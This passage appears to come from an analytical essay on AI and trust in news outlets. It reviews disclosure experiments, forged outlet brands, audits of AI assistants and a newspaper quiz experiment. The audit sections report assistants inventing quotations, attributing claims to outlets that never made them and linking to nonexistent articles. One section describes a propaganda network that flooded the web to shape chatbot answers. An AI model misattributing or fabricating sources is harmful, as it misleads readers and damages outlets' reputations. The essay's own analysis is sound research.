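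The researchers excluded six people for missing a disclosure. Experiments on labels for types of news story also found that ordinary readers often overlook labels, so the average effect is probably smaller outside a laboratory.

Subscribing and checking sources measured different things. In interviews, people said they mostly looked up a source because the subject interested them, so the extra checking may not be a sign of distrust, and may even be useful if it leads them to the original reporting. Trust and value for money both mattered more when they decided whether to subscribe. One participant saw no point in subscribing to an outlet that made most of its articles with AI, because "I can just get the news myself", which could be a reason not to pay even for an outlet they fully trusted.

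Surveys suggest that many people would prefer not to read news made by AI. Toff and Simon cite a representative 2023 Swiss study in which 29 per cent of people were willing to read news made entirely by AI, compared with 84 per cent for news made without it. People were most open to AI-made news on routine subjects such as the weather and stock markets. But general survey answers may not predict what people do when an interesting headline appears on their phone, and most AI-written articles carry no label that could put them off.

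### Whether readers object to AI or to unchecked work

Altay and Gilardi think people rate AI-labelled headlines lower because they assume AI did everything without human supervision. If that is the main reason, outlets can easily address it by having an editor check the text and telling readers that they do so.

A large survey only partly supports this explanation. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), YouGov asked about 12,000 people in six countries how comfortable they were with news made in different ways. Only 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62 per cent for news made entirely by people. The figure was 21 per cent for AI-made news with some human oversight, and 43 per cent when a person led the work and AI helped. People therefore seem to care more about who does most of the work than about whether a person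 checks it at the end.

However, many people may doubt that this oversight happens. Only 33 per cent thought that editors always or often check what AI produces before publishing it. The share was 57 per cent among people who strongly trusted the news and 19 per cent among those who strongly distrusted it. A reader who distrusts an outlet has little reason to believe its promise of human review.

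Toff and Simon found that the label reduced trust most among people who trust the news, which complicates this explanation. If people lost trust because they assumed nobody had checked the article, the loss should have been largest among people who distrust the news, since they are the least likely to believe that articles are checked. But distrustful people may have had little trust left to lose, or may have assumed the worst about the outlet before they saw a label.

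The detailed disclosures in Prajod and colleagues' experiment count more directly against the explanation that readers assume nobody checked the work. People were told in these disclosures that a human had reviewed every article, yet fewer wanted to subscribe than when there was no disclosure. The assumption probably accounts for some of the lost trust, but some of the loss remains even when an outlet says that a human checked the work. Schilke and Reimann's idea that people consider AI an improper way to do the job would help to explain the rest.

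People also seem to think that publishers will gain more from AI than readers will. In the 2025 survey, the share who expected AI to make news cheaper to produce was 39 percentage points larger than the share who expected the opposite, but the share who expected it to make news less trustworthy was 19 points larger than the share who expected it to make news more trustworthy. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an outlet that uses AI to avoid paying for reporting and editing exposes readers to the resulting errors. Readers may benefit, though, if the outlet uses AI to let reporters read more documents.

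Readers are more comfortable with some of these uses than others, but they can't tell from a label reading only "made with AI" which use it refers to. In the same survey, 55 per cent were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, 33 per cent with AI writing the text of an article and 19 per cent with an artificial presenter or author. Suppose the newspaper in Ohio tells the woman that it used AI to search thousands of company documents for mentions of solvent, and that a reporter then read the ones it found. She has little reason to trust the story less. If AI had written the former employees' quotations, she would have good reason to trust it less. A vague label might lead her to treat the two cases alike.

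So far, this reluctance has not faded as AI has become more familiar, although some people expect it to. In the same six countries, the share of people who use tools such as ChatGPT every week rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025 and 51 per cent in 2026 (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) extended the survey to nine countries. According to fg-zettelkasten's research notes on the report (2026, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*), 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19 per cent with AI-made news under human oversight and 67 per cent with news made by people. The 12 per cent figure has not changed since 2024 (Coats, 2026, *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds*).

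The comfort gap between human-made and AI-made news was 50 points in 2025 and 55 in 2026. The three added countries may account for some of the increase, but the gap shows no sign of closing. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion. Russell and colleagues found the most AI in that same part of the leading American newspapers.

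Comparisons between individuals give more mixed results. In Toff and Simon's sample, 16 per cent of people who had heard a lot about AI in newsrooms thought it wrote news better than humans, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. But the 2026 survey found that people who knew more about AI trusted it slightly less after the researchers controlled for how many AI tools people had heard of, apparently because those who knew more understood its limitations.

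Using a chatbot is also different from reading an AI-written article that an editor has checked, and people may rarely notice when they are reading such an article. In 2026, only 24 per cent of people in the nine countries recalled seeing an AI label on news in the past week. In 2025, 28 per cent of people in the six countries surveyed said they saw such labels at least weekly. If outlets disclose their use of AI mainly after something has gone wrong, readers will mostly become familiar with its failures.

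### Whether it pays an outlet to stay silent

More than 80 per cent of the people in Toff and Simon's experiment said that outlets should tell readers when they use AI, yet labelling its use of AI lowered trust in an outlet. Toff and Simon call this the paradox of AI disclosure. An outlet can avoid the immediate loss of trust by concealing its use of AI, but it risks losing trust later if somebody finds out.

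A rough calculation suggests that hiding AI use would damage an outlet's rating less, on average, than labelling it if the chance of exposure is below about one in four. The label lowered the rating of "Intelligent Press" by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 4 per cent of the range. In the earlier experiments on invented news sources, one false story lowered a source's rating by about 16 per cent of the range. The calculation assumes that exposure of hidden AI use would do as much damage as a false story. The damage could be much smaller if readers do not care, or much larger if they conclude that the outlet has been deceiving them for years. The experiments also used different outlets and questions, so the estimate is only an illustration.

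Readers are unlikely to expose an outlet's use of AI by themselves. Dibia cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people identified AI-written personal profiles with 50 to 52 per cent accuracy, hardly better than guessing. People who use AI for writing every day do much better, and detectors can now scan whole archives. Because articles stay online, an outlet also has to consider that somebody may check them later with a newer detector. But an audit like Russell and colleagues' damages a newspaper only if its readers hear about the result, and the researchers deliberately avoided accusing individual outlets.

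Factual errors are easier to find. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a supplement with a summer reading list on which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for the outside company that supplied the supplement. Anyone could expose the mistake by searching for a title, and the story soon spread far beyond Chicago.

Because its name was on the list, the newspaper took the blame for work that its own reporters had not written and that it had not checked. AI can also enter a newspaper in less visible ways. Russell and colleagues describe an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* that Pangram classed as human-written but contained a quotation apparently generated by AI. Whoever supplied the quotation had probably used AI to write it, and the reporter may not have known. An outlet that wanted to disclose all its AI use would have to question its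 contributors, suppliers and interviewees as well as its staff.

The reading list clearly embarrassed the Sun-Times, but it is much less clear whether it did lasting damage. A fall in subscriptions would not settle the question, because local newspapers lose subscribers for many reasons. A good test would have been to ask the same readers how much they trusted the paper before the list appeared and again several months later, and to compare their answers with those of readers of a similar paper that had no scandal. Even that would not show whether readers were punishing the use of AI or the invented books, because a newspaper would also have lost trust if a person had made up the books.

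Undisclosed AI can disappoint readers even when it gets no facts wrong. Russell and colleagues also found AI-generated replies in *Dear Annie*, a popular advice column on many newspaper websites. The advice may have been sensible, but people who write to an advice columnist expect a person to have thought about their problem. The researchers did not measure how readers reacted. A case like this would better test whether people object to concealment itself, because no invented book or false claim would confuse the result.

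The effect of exposing AI use seems to depend on who responds to it. Exposure led Brown Brothers Media to stop publishing, at least for a time, but the company relied on Google for visitors and probably had few loyal readers to lose. In the book market, suspicion can have little visible effect. Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found one book that still averaged 4.1 out of five stars, although half of its critical reviews said that AI had written it. Some reviewers gave specific evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" simply to mean shallow or formulaic, so an honest newspaper with dull prose could face the same accusation.

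The studies by Toff and Simon and by Prajod and colleagues both used invented outlets, so they don't show how readers respond when an outlet with a good reputation discloses its use of AI. A reader who has relied on a newspaper for twenty years might assume it checks its AI text as carefully as everything else, or feel more let down than a new reader would. In the 2025 survey, 43 per cent of people expected large differences in how responsibly outlets would use AI, and 28 per cent expected small ones. Two of Prajod and colleagues' participants said they cared more about who made a disclosure than about what it contained.

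An outlet without such a reputation can still lose less by disclosing its use of AI. Most of Prajod and colleagues' interviewees preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it made people less willing to subscribe, and many suggested a short note that readers could expand. There is better evidence for Toff and Simon's list of sources. If listing sources cut the loss caused by a label from 0.4 points to 0.1, an outlet would do better to disclose whenever its chance of being found out was above about one in sixteen.

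## When AI assistants and forgers come between an outlet and its readers

An outlet can decide what to tell readers about its own use of AI, but it has much less control over a forged page that carries its logo or a chatbot that misquotes it to someone who never visits its website.

An outlet's reputation can help readers judge a report only if they know whether the outlet really published it. If the report turns out to be false, they also need to know whose mistake it was. Readers who credit an outlet with something it never published are likely to believe it too readily, and may blame the outlet if it proves false.

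### Forged news brands

Many fake news sites use invented names. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a Russian network of 167 sites that included the *Boston Times* and the *Flagstaff Post*. Such sites look like local newspapers but have no real newspaper's record to draw on. Other forgers copy an existing outlet so that they can exploit its record. In 2022 the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed a Russian campaign, which it called Doppelganger, that had cloned the websites of at least 17 outlets, including *Bild* and the *Guardian*.

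A more recent forgery, a video that imitated the French magazine Le Point, claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Le Point had never reported this. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). When researchers asked several chatbots about the claim in July 2026, Meta AI answered that it came from a report by Le Point. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, and even a reader who got that far would not have learned that Le Point had published no such report.

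The forgery therefore got past a widely used assistant's checks, but this does not show how many people saw the video or believed it. Even view counts would be a poor measure of belief, because many people who see a clip scroll past it or laugh at it. The headline experiments by Dias and colleagues give a better idea of how falsely using an outlet's name can affect belief. Adding a mainstream outlet's name raised belief mainly in implausible headlines, and a story that needs a forged source is often implausible.

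Forgeries also make genuine reports less convincing. The reader who thought her mayor had a 0.1 probability of resigning raised it to 0.91 when a trusted outlet reported it, because the outlet's likelihood ratio was 90. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody circulates a forged report of the resignation under the outlet's name, whatever the mayor's plans are. For an item that carries the name, the ratio falls to:

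(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15

Her belief now reaches only 0.63, although the outlet is as careful as before.

She can undo most of this damage quite easily by looking for the story on the outlet's own website. If it is there, the ratio is 90 again. If it isn't, she has good reason to suspect a forgery, because an outlet rarely hides its own scoop. Even readers who distrust an outlet's reporting can usually believe it about what it has published. Provenance data can help with the same check. But people mostly check items that look suspicious, and a familiar name makes an item look less so.

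### Assistants that misreport their sources

AI assistants are chatbots and search features that generate answers to questions, often citing news outlets. They can attach an outlet's name to words it never published, though nobody designs them to impersonate outlets.

The largest test of how often this happens is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants, asking each to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them.

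| Answers with a significant problem | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| With sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |

Sourcing problems included links to pages that did not contain the claim, answers with no source at all, and unverifiable statements about sources. Gemini accounts for much of the total. Without it, about 34 per cent of answers would have had a significant problem and about 18 per cent a sourcing problem. The four assistants differed much less in accuracy. Each made significant errors in 18 to 22 per cent of its answers.

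Some of the errors were in quotations. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer contained two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. It also changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy.

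Other errors attributed to outlets opinions or findings they had never published. Gemini told the Canadian broadcaster CBC what "CBC News emphasizes" about the causes of the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Several assistants linked to nonexistent articles, including some with addresses on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had removed an article without explanation.

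The headline of the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) goes further than these results, because it gives the rate of misrepresentation as 45 per cent. That figure is the share of answers with a significant problem, and an accurate answer with no link can count as one. The graders also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were supposed to use, and some of those organisations were in legal disputes with AI companies. They did not grade human-written summaries for comparison. Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's work may have worsened the results, since Gemini often named the broadcaster without using its articles.

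The audit tested assistants in mid-2025, when they were already improving. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two tests, even though the first used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones.

Later audits used different questions, so they cannot show how much the 45 per cent has changed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC articles in six languages, usually less than a day old. The best four models got more than 90 per cent right. On another day, the researchers asked the same questions with and without answer options. Accuracy was 87 per cent with the options and about 71 per cent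 without them.

The models did much worse when a question contained a false detail, as it might if a reader had misremembered a story. Models that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on these. The researchers attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors in the main test to a model failing to find a relevant page or using one with different details, and only about 3 per cent to misreading the right page. On short factual questions, at least, assistants now seem more likely to use the wrong source than to misread the right one.

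Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, while 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or the choice of sources, so the failure rate depends heavily on the criteria. NPR cites a study of the AI summaries above Google's search results in which the cited sources did not support about one claim in nine. Most of those claims had no citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

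### Whom readers blame

An AI assistant's mistake harms an outlet's reputation only if readers blame the outlet for it. In BBC research with the polling firm Ipsos, 42 per cent of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people and six workshops. When asked who was at fault for an error, 20 per cent of respondents blamed the AI technology, 18 per cent the company behind it and 13 per cent the news provider. Workshop participants tended to blame the assistant for technical slips, such as a wrong date, but put more of the blame on the outlet named in the summary when a mistake changed the meaning of a story. One woman said that seeing the BBC's name beside an error almost made her not want to believe the listed sources.

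These answers are weak evidence of what people will do. Respondents learned of the error from the survey question, but in ordinary life they would have to notice it themselves. Answering on instinct, 64 per cent agreed that it is important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38 per cent said they would question an AI summary. Some workshop participants who had promised to be more careful went back to skimming when a later summary looked tidy and cited familiar names. It is also easier to tell a pollster that one would trust an outlet less than to give up a favourite news site.

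The survey included an experiment, but it tested trust in AI. Half the participants saw only an AI summary, and the other half also read that journalists had found errors in it. The share who instinctively rejected the idea of trusting AI to summarise news rose by 11 percentage points after participants learned that summaries could contain mistakes. To test whether people blame an outlet for an AI's mistakes, researchers could show everyone the same mistaken summary, name the outlet in only half of the copies, and measure trust in that outlet a week later. They could also record which outlets' articles people then opened, so that the findings would not depend only on self-reports.

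The experiments by Altay and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. After a false story, people lost about as much trust in an acquaintance who had merely shared it as in an outlet. People may therefore blame whoever's name is attached to a false story without asking who wrote it. But an AI summary carries at least two names, the assistant's and the outlet's, and these experiments cannot show how people would divide the blame between them.

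A reader who finds an error in an AI assistant's summary of a news story, and can't tell whether the assistant or the outlet made it, should blame the outlet a little. Suppose a newspaper gets 2 per cent of its stories wrong and the assistant garbles 10 per cent of the stories it summarises. If these errors are independent, 11.8 per cent of the summaries will be false, and the newspaper will have been wrong in about 17 per cent of those (0.02 ÷ 0.118). The reader could usually find out who made the mistake by opening the original article.

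Misplaced blame also weakens an outlet's reason to be accurate, because the outlet may lose its good name whatever it does. Suppose that every year there is a 5 per cent chance that the established newspaper's readers desert it over something a forger or an assistant made up. In the model of an outlet's incentives, its discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.855, and the gain that would make a fabrication worth the risk drops from 2.7 years' income to about 1.8.

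### How many people get news from assistants

Few people get news from AI assistants, but the number is growing. In the Digital News Report, the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026. Among people under 35 it was 16 per cent, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

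Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives a higher figure. *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in Ofcom's 2026 survey, 21 per cent of adults had used AI for news in the past month, and 13 per cent had used ChatGPT. The figure is higher partly because Ofcom asked about a month and the Reuters Institute about a week. Over the same month, 80 per cent of British adults had seen or heard BBC news in some form, so most people who use assistants probably still get news in other ways.

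The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from the Digital News Report that 44 per cent of active users trust AI-generated news. It puts the share who regularly click through to the original sources at 4 per cent. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites the same report but says 42 per cent of chatbot users always or often click through. The two figures are consistent if the 4 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed and about 10 per cent of those people use chatbots. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

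Most users of AI assistants often see an outlet's name, if at all, beside words the outlet did not write. In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Luis Jiménez, who manages partnerships for the EBU's news service, complains that AI companies hide bylines and editorial principles from audiences. A reader who never opens the article also misses the caveats, the reporter's account of the evidence and any correction at the bottom.

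### Which outlets assistants choose

An assistant also affects which outlets its users hear about. Suzgun and colleagues drew all their questions from BBC articles and told the models to cite their sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, but GPT-5 did so in only 0.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. GPT-5 and Claude still got 85 and 90 per cent of the questions right, respectively, so they must usually have found the same facts elsewhere.

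The differences probably have more to do with law than with quality. The BBC tells many AI companies' programs not to copy its pages and has threatened legal action against companies that do. A company that complies will seldom cite the BBC, however good the BBC's reporting is. Language also affects which sources the models cite. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and they sometimes gave a wrong answer because an English page had a different figure from the Hindi article.

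A reader therefore learns very little about an outlet from its absence from an assistant's answer. She also learns little from the number of links, because models that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third of the six models for accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them in 98 per cent of its answers and ranked fifth. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, who took part in the earlier audit, called some links "ceremonial citations" because the links gave an impression of research without supporting the claims.

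Propagandists have tried to influence which sources assistants use. In 2024, a Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles, apparently meant more for chatbots than for people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims then doubled in a year. NewsGuard attributed this partly to the fact that chatbots had begun to search the web and declined fewer questions, changes that also made them more useful.

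NPR and NewsGuard's July 2026 test is more reassuring, and it also compares assistants with the ordinary search engines people would otherwise use. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

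The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also left a story completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though the researchers judged the search engines leniently. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so it could pass even if a user would probably have clicked on a false link. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links themselves. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half.

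Thirty questions in English cannot represent everything people ask, and Google objected that such questions are rare. Assistants may do well on these stories partly because fact-checkers have already written about them. Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are less accurate when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The woman in Ohio would be in that position if she asked about the river, because only one newspaper has investigated the leak and no fact-checker has looked into it.

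Assistants sometimes assess a source as a professional fact-checker would. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Asked about the same petition in another test, Microsoft's Copilot cited an article on AmigoNews.net without any warning. NewsGuard describes the site as one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

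*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for seven Chinese chatbots. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed, but it does not attribute a falsehood to an outlet.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Three produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening web pages that explained the sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This shows that people can use assistants to get around sanctions. It is weaker evidence that assistants choose bad sources, because RSF asked for these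 outlets by name, and a reader who does the same knows where the news comes from.

### Whether assistants can rate outlets

If assistants judged outlets well, they could help readers assess unfamiliar newspapers and websites. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, compared nine models' ratings of outlets with experts' ratings. The average correlation between a model and the experts was a moderate 0.50, while the average correlation between models was 0.79. By Goldman's reasoning, a reader who gets the same answer about an outlet from three assistants has learned less than she might think, because the models probably share their mistakes. The models' ratings of American outlets also showed a liberal bias.

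*The simulation of judgment in large language models* (Loru and colleagues, 2025) found that six models' verdicts largely matched those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. But the models seemed to rely more on wording and on associations from their training than on the kind of reasoning people use. This method may work for well-known sites, whose reputations appear in many texts, but it should work less well for a new site that copies the prose of a respectable newspaper.

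People respond to an AI's verdict on a headline. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) showed 21 political headlines to each of 1,000 people. One group saw only the headlines. A second also saw labels from GroundNews, which classifies the political bias of news coverage, and a third saw the same labels reversed. The fourth saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's accuracy. Everyone rated how accurate each headline was and how likely they would be to share it.

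The title of the study overstates its results. ChatGPT's assessments raised people's willingness to share more than the GroundNews labels did, but the GroundNews labels raised perceived accuracy slightly more. The reversed labels also raised perceived accuracy, even though they were wrong, so people seem to have reacted partly to the presence of a label. The comparison is also uneven, because participants had to judge accuracy, which ChatGPT assessed directly, while the GroundNews labels described bias.

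ChatGPT's advantage was that its assessments had a similar effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives, whereas the GroundNews labels had less effect on conservatives than on the other two groups. People also gave higher ratings to headlines that ChatGPT had called accurate than to those it had called inaccurate. Some of that difference may reflect the headlines themselves, since people might have found the ones ChatGPT called accurate more plausible anyway. The results show that people listen to ChatGPT, but not that it helped them tell accurate headlines from inaccurate ones.

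### Borrowed trust or a new authority

People may trust an assistant's answer because it cites outlets they already trust. If so, the assistant's credibility comes from those outlets, and their reputations still help people decide what to believe. Or people may trust the assistant itself, in which case the outlet's name hardly matters.

A survey from July 2026 seems to support the idea that AI answers borrow trust from the sources they cite. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in Britain for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Trust in an AI answer was above 90 per cent when people completely trusted the cited source, around 25 per cent when they were neutral, and around 10 per cent when they completely distrusted it. Reeves (2026), presenting the results for the AOP in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, concludes that a respected publisher's name makes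 people trust the answer.

The AOP's members would benefit from that conclusion, because they want AI companies to value their work more. The survey also shows only a correlation. Trusting people will tend to trust both the BBC and the answer that cites it, and cynics will trust neither. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people the same answer and randomly varying whether it cites a trusted outlet, an unknown one or nothing. Still, personality alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 90 and 10 per cent.

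BBC and Ipsos provide some evidence for both explanations. Their earlier research found that people scan an AI answer for dates, figures and named sources, and are more likely to accept the answer when they find them. That looks like borrowing, and it works even if the named source never made the claim. But just over a third of UK adults, and half of those under 35, said they trust AI to produce accurate summaries, without reference to any outlet. Some thought a machine was less likely than a person to be wrong or biased. Hoq and colleagues' participants responded to ChatGPT's verdict even though no outlet vouched for it.

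Borrowing seems to describe fairly well how people judge a single answer, but it does not explain why they asked an assistant in the first place. Someone who has asked an assistant a hundred questions and rarely caught a mistake has started to give it a reputation of its own, much as Goldman's layperson does with an expert whose predictions come true. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time encourages a reliance that a much worse system would not.

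An AI assistant's reputation is harder to test than a newspaper's. A newspaper publishes the same article to everybody, so a rival, a lawyer or the company it accuses can find an error and expose it. An assistant gives its answer to one reader, and may answer somebody else differently a minute later. If the reader doesn't check the answer, probably nobody will. Audits can show how often an assistant is wrong, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. The cited outlet's reputation can still help the reader judge that, provided she opens the link and finds the claim there.

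Outlets also have less to gain from a good reputation if readers never visit them. The EBU and BBC note that the Financial Times has lost 25 to 30 per cent of its traffic from search, and assistants may add to such losses. A publisher can block AI companies from using its articles, but then assistants will answer from other sources. If the newspaper in Ohio blocked them, a neighbour who asked an assistant about the river might get only the business site's report that the plant had released nothing but cooling water.

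## Whether fear of AI fakes drives readers from trusted outlets or towards them

AI assistants may draw readers away from news outlets, but fear of AI fakes could bring some back. People who can no longer tell which pictures are real might give up on the news or rely more on the few sources they trust. The economist Filipe Campante suspected that trustworthiness would become more valuable as it became scarcer, according to a Nieman Lab extract in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. He and three colleagues tested the idea on readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers.

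### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited people to take a survey that contained a short quiz. It emailed subscribers and showed a pop-up to 1 per cent of visitors to its website, and 17,199 people took part. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, and Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) presented fuller results under the same title in July 2026.

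Each person took one of two quizzes, chosen at random. The first showed three pairs of pictures, each with a real photograph and an AI-generated image, and asked whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. The second replaced the AI-generated images with the real photographs they were based on, and asked which countries the pictures were taken in. Both groups looked at similar news pictures, but only the first had to think about fakes.

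In the AI quiz, participants gave the right answer 28 per cent of the time, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing at random among the four options. About 2 per cent of participants got all three pairs right, and more than a third got none. In the geography quiz, 88 per cent of answers were right.

Participants then said how problematic they thought disinformation was, how much they trusted six outlets and platforms, and what they would pay for a subscription. The researchers could also track visits to the newspaper's pages by about 6,000 participants and see whether those participants cancelled their subscriptions.

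The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations, from roughly 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale that ends at 6. It also slightly lowered trust in every outlet and platform, including the newspaper that sent the quiz.

| Outlet or platform | Trust after the geography quiz (0 to 3) | Difference after the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.02 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.02 |
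| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.03 |

The reported fall in trust is 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 abstract and 0.05 in the 2026 slides. Both figures may be right. In the detailed results, trust in each outlet fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, while the average of the six ratings fell by 0.09, because average ratings vary less from person to person than ratings of a single outlet. The fall is small on either measure. For the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, it is equivalent to one participant in 50 lowering their rating by a point.

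Yet over the next three days, the people who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5 per cent more daily visits to the newspaper than the geography group, after adjusting for how often each person had visited before. That is one extra visit per reader every nine days. The difference then shrank to about 1.4 per cent in days 6 to 10 and 0.7 per cent in days 16 to 20. In *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, written for a publishers' trade body, Price (2025) reports that the effect lasted more than two weeks. This overstates the evidence, because from the sixth day onwards the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

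The effect on subscriptions took longer to appear. The groups did not clearly differ after two months, but after five, about 97.1 per cent of the AI group still subscribed, compared with 95.9 per cent of the geography group. The researchers give the gap as 1.1 or 1.2 percentage points and say this means cancellations fell by about a third. They estimate that the same effect across the newspaper's subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year.

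A third fewer cancellations amounts to only about 37 subscribers, because few people cancel and each group had some 3,000 tracked people. The margin of error runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the true effect could be a quarter of the estimate or nearly twice as large. It is also odd that a four-minute quiz would affect subscriptions months after its effect on visits had faded. Perhaps a few readers who were thinking of leaving changed their minds in the first weeks and never reconsidered. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) warn in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a review of research on the news market, that automatic billing and the bother of cancelling make renewals a poor measure of what readers want. Both groups faced the same billing, so this cannot explain the gap between them, but some who stayed may not have got round to leaving.

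On average, the amount people said they would pay for a subscription did not change. Price reports a 3.5 per cent rise among those who struggled with the quiz, but the researchers could only identify this group afterwards.

The two quizzes also differed in difficulty, so part of the effect might come from failing a test rather than from learning about AI. The researchers found that people in the geography group who thought their quiz was hard behaved much like those who thought it was easy. This is some evidence against that explanation, but few people found the geography quiz as hard as most people found the AI quiz. A geography quiz with the same 28 per cent success rate would have separated the two explanations.

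The researchers registered their main outcomes in advance rather than choosing them after seeing the results. The registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), describes the expected direction of differences between kinds of reader as ambiguous. The extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper heavily, while light readers showed no change. But light readers visited only about once every three days, so a 2.5 per cent rise in their visits would have been impossible to detect.

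In February 2026, a survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no difference in attitudes between those who had taken the AI quiz and those who had not. For concern about disinformation, the result rules out an effect larger than about a third of the original one. The result is much less informative about trust in the newspaper, because almost everyone in this sample gave it the highest possible rating.

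### How trust can fall while demand rises

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a model in which readers choose outlets to get accurate information. An outlet is less useful to them when its errors have a higher variance, which is the average squared distance between its reports and the truth.

Suppose the trusted outlet's reports have an error variance of 1 and a rival's have a variance of 2. Generative AI adds 2 to the rival's variance because fakes slip into what it publishes. The trusted outlet checks its material, so its variance rises by only a fraction α of that amount, or 2α. A reader who combines reports from both should weight each outlet by one divided by its variance, so their relative weight depends on the ratio of the two variances.

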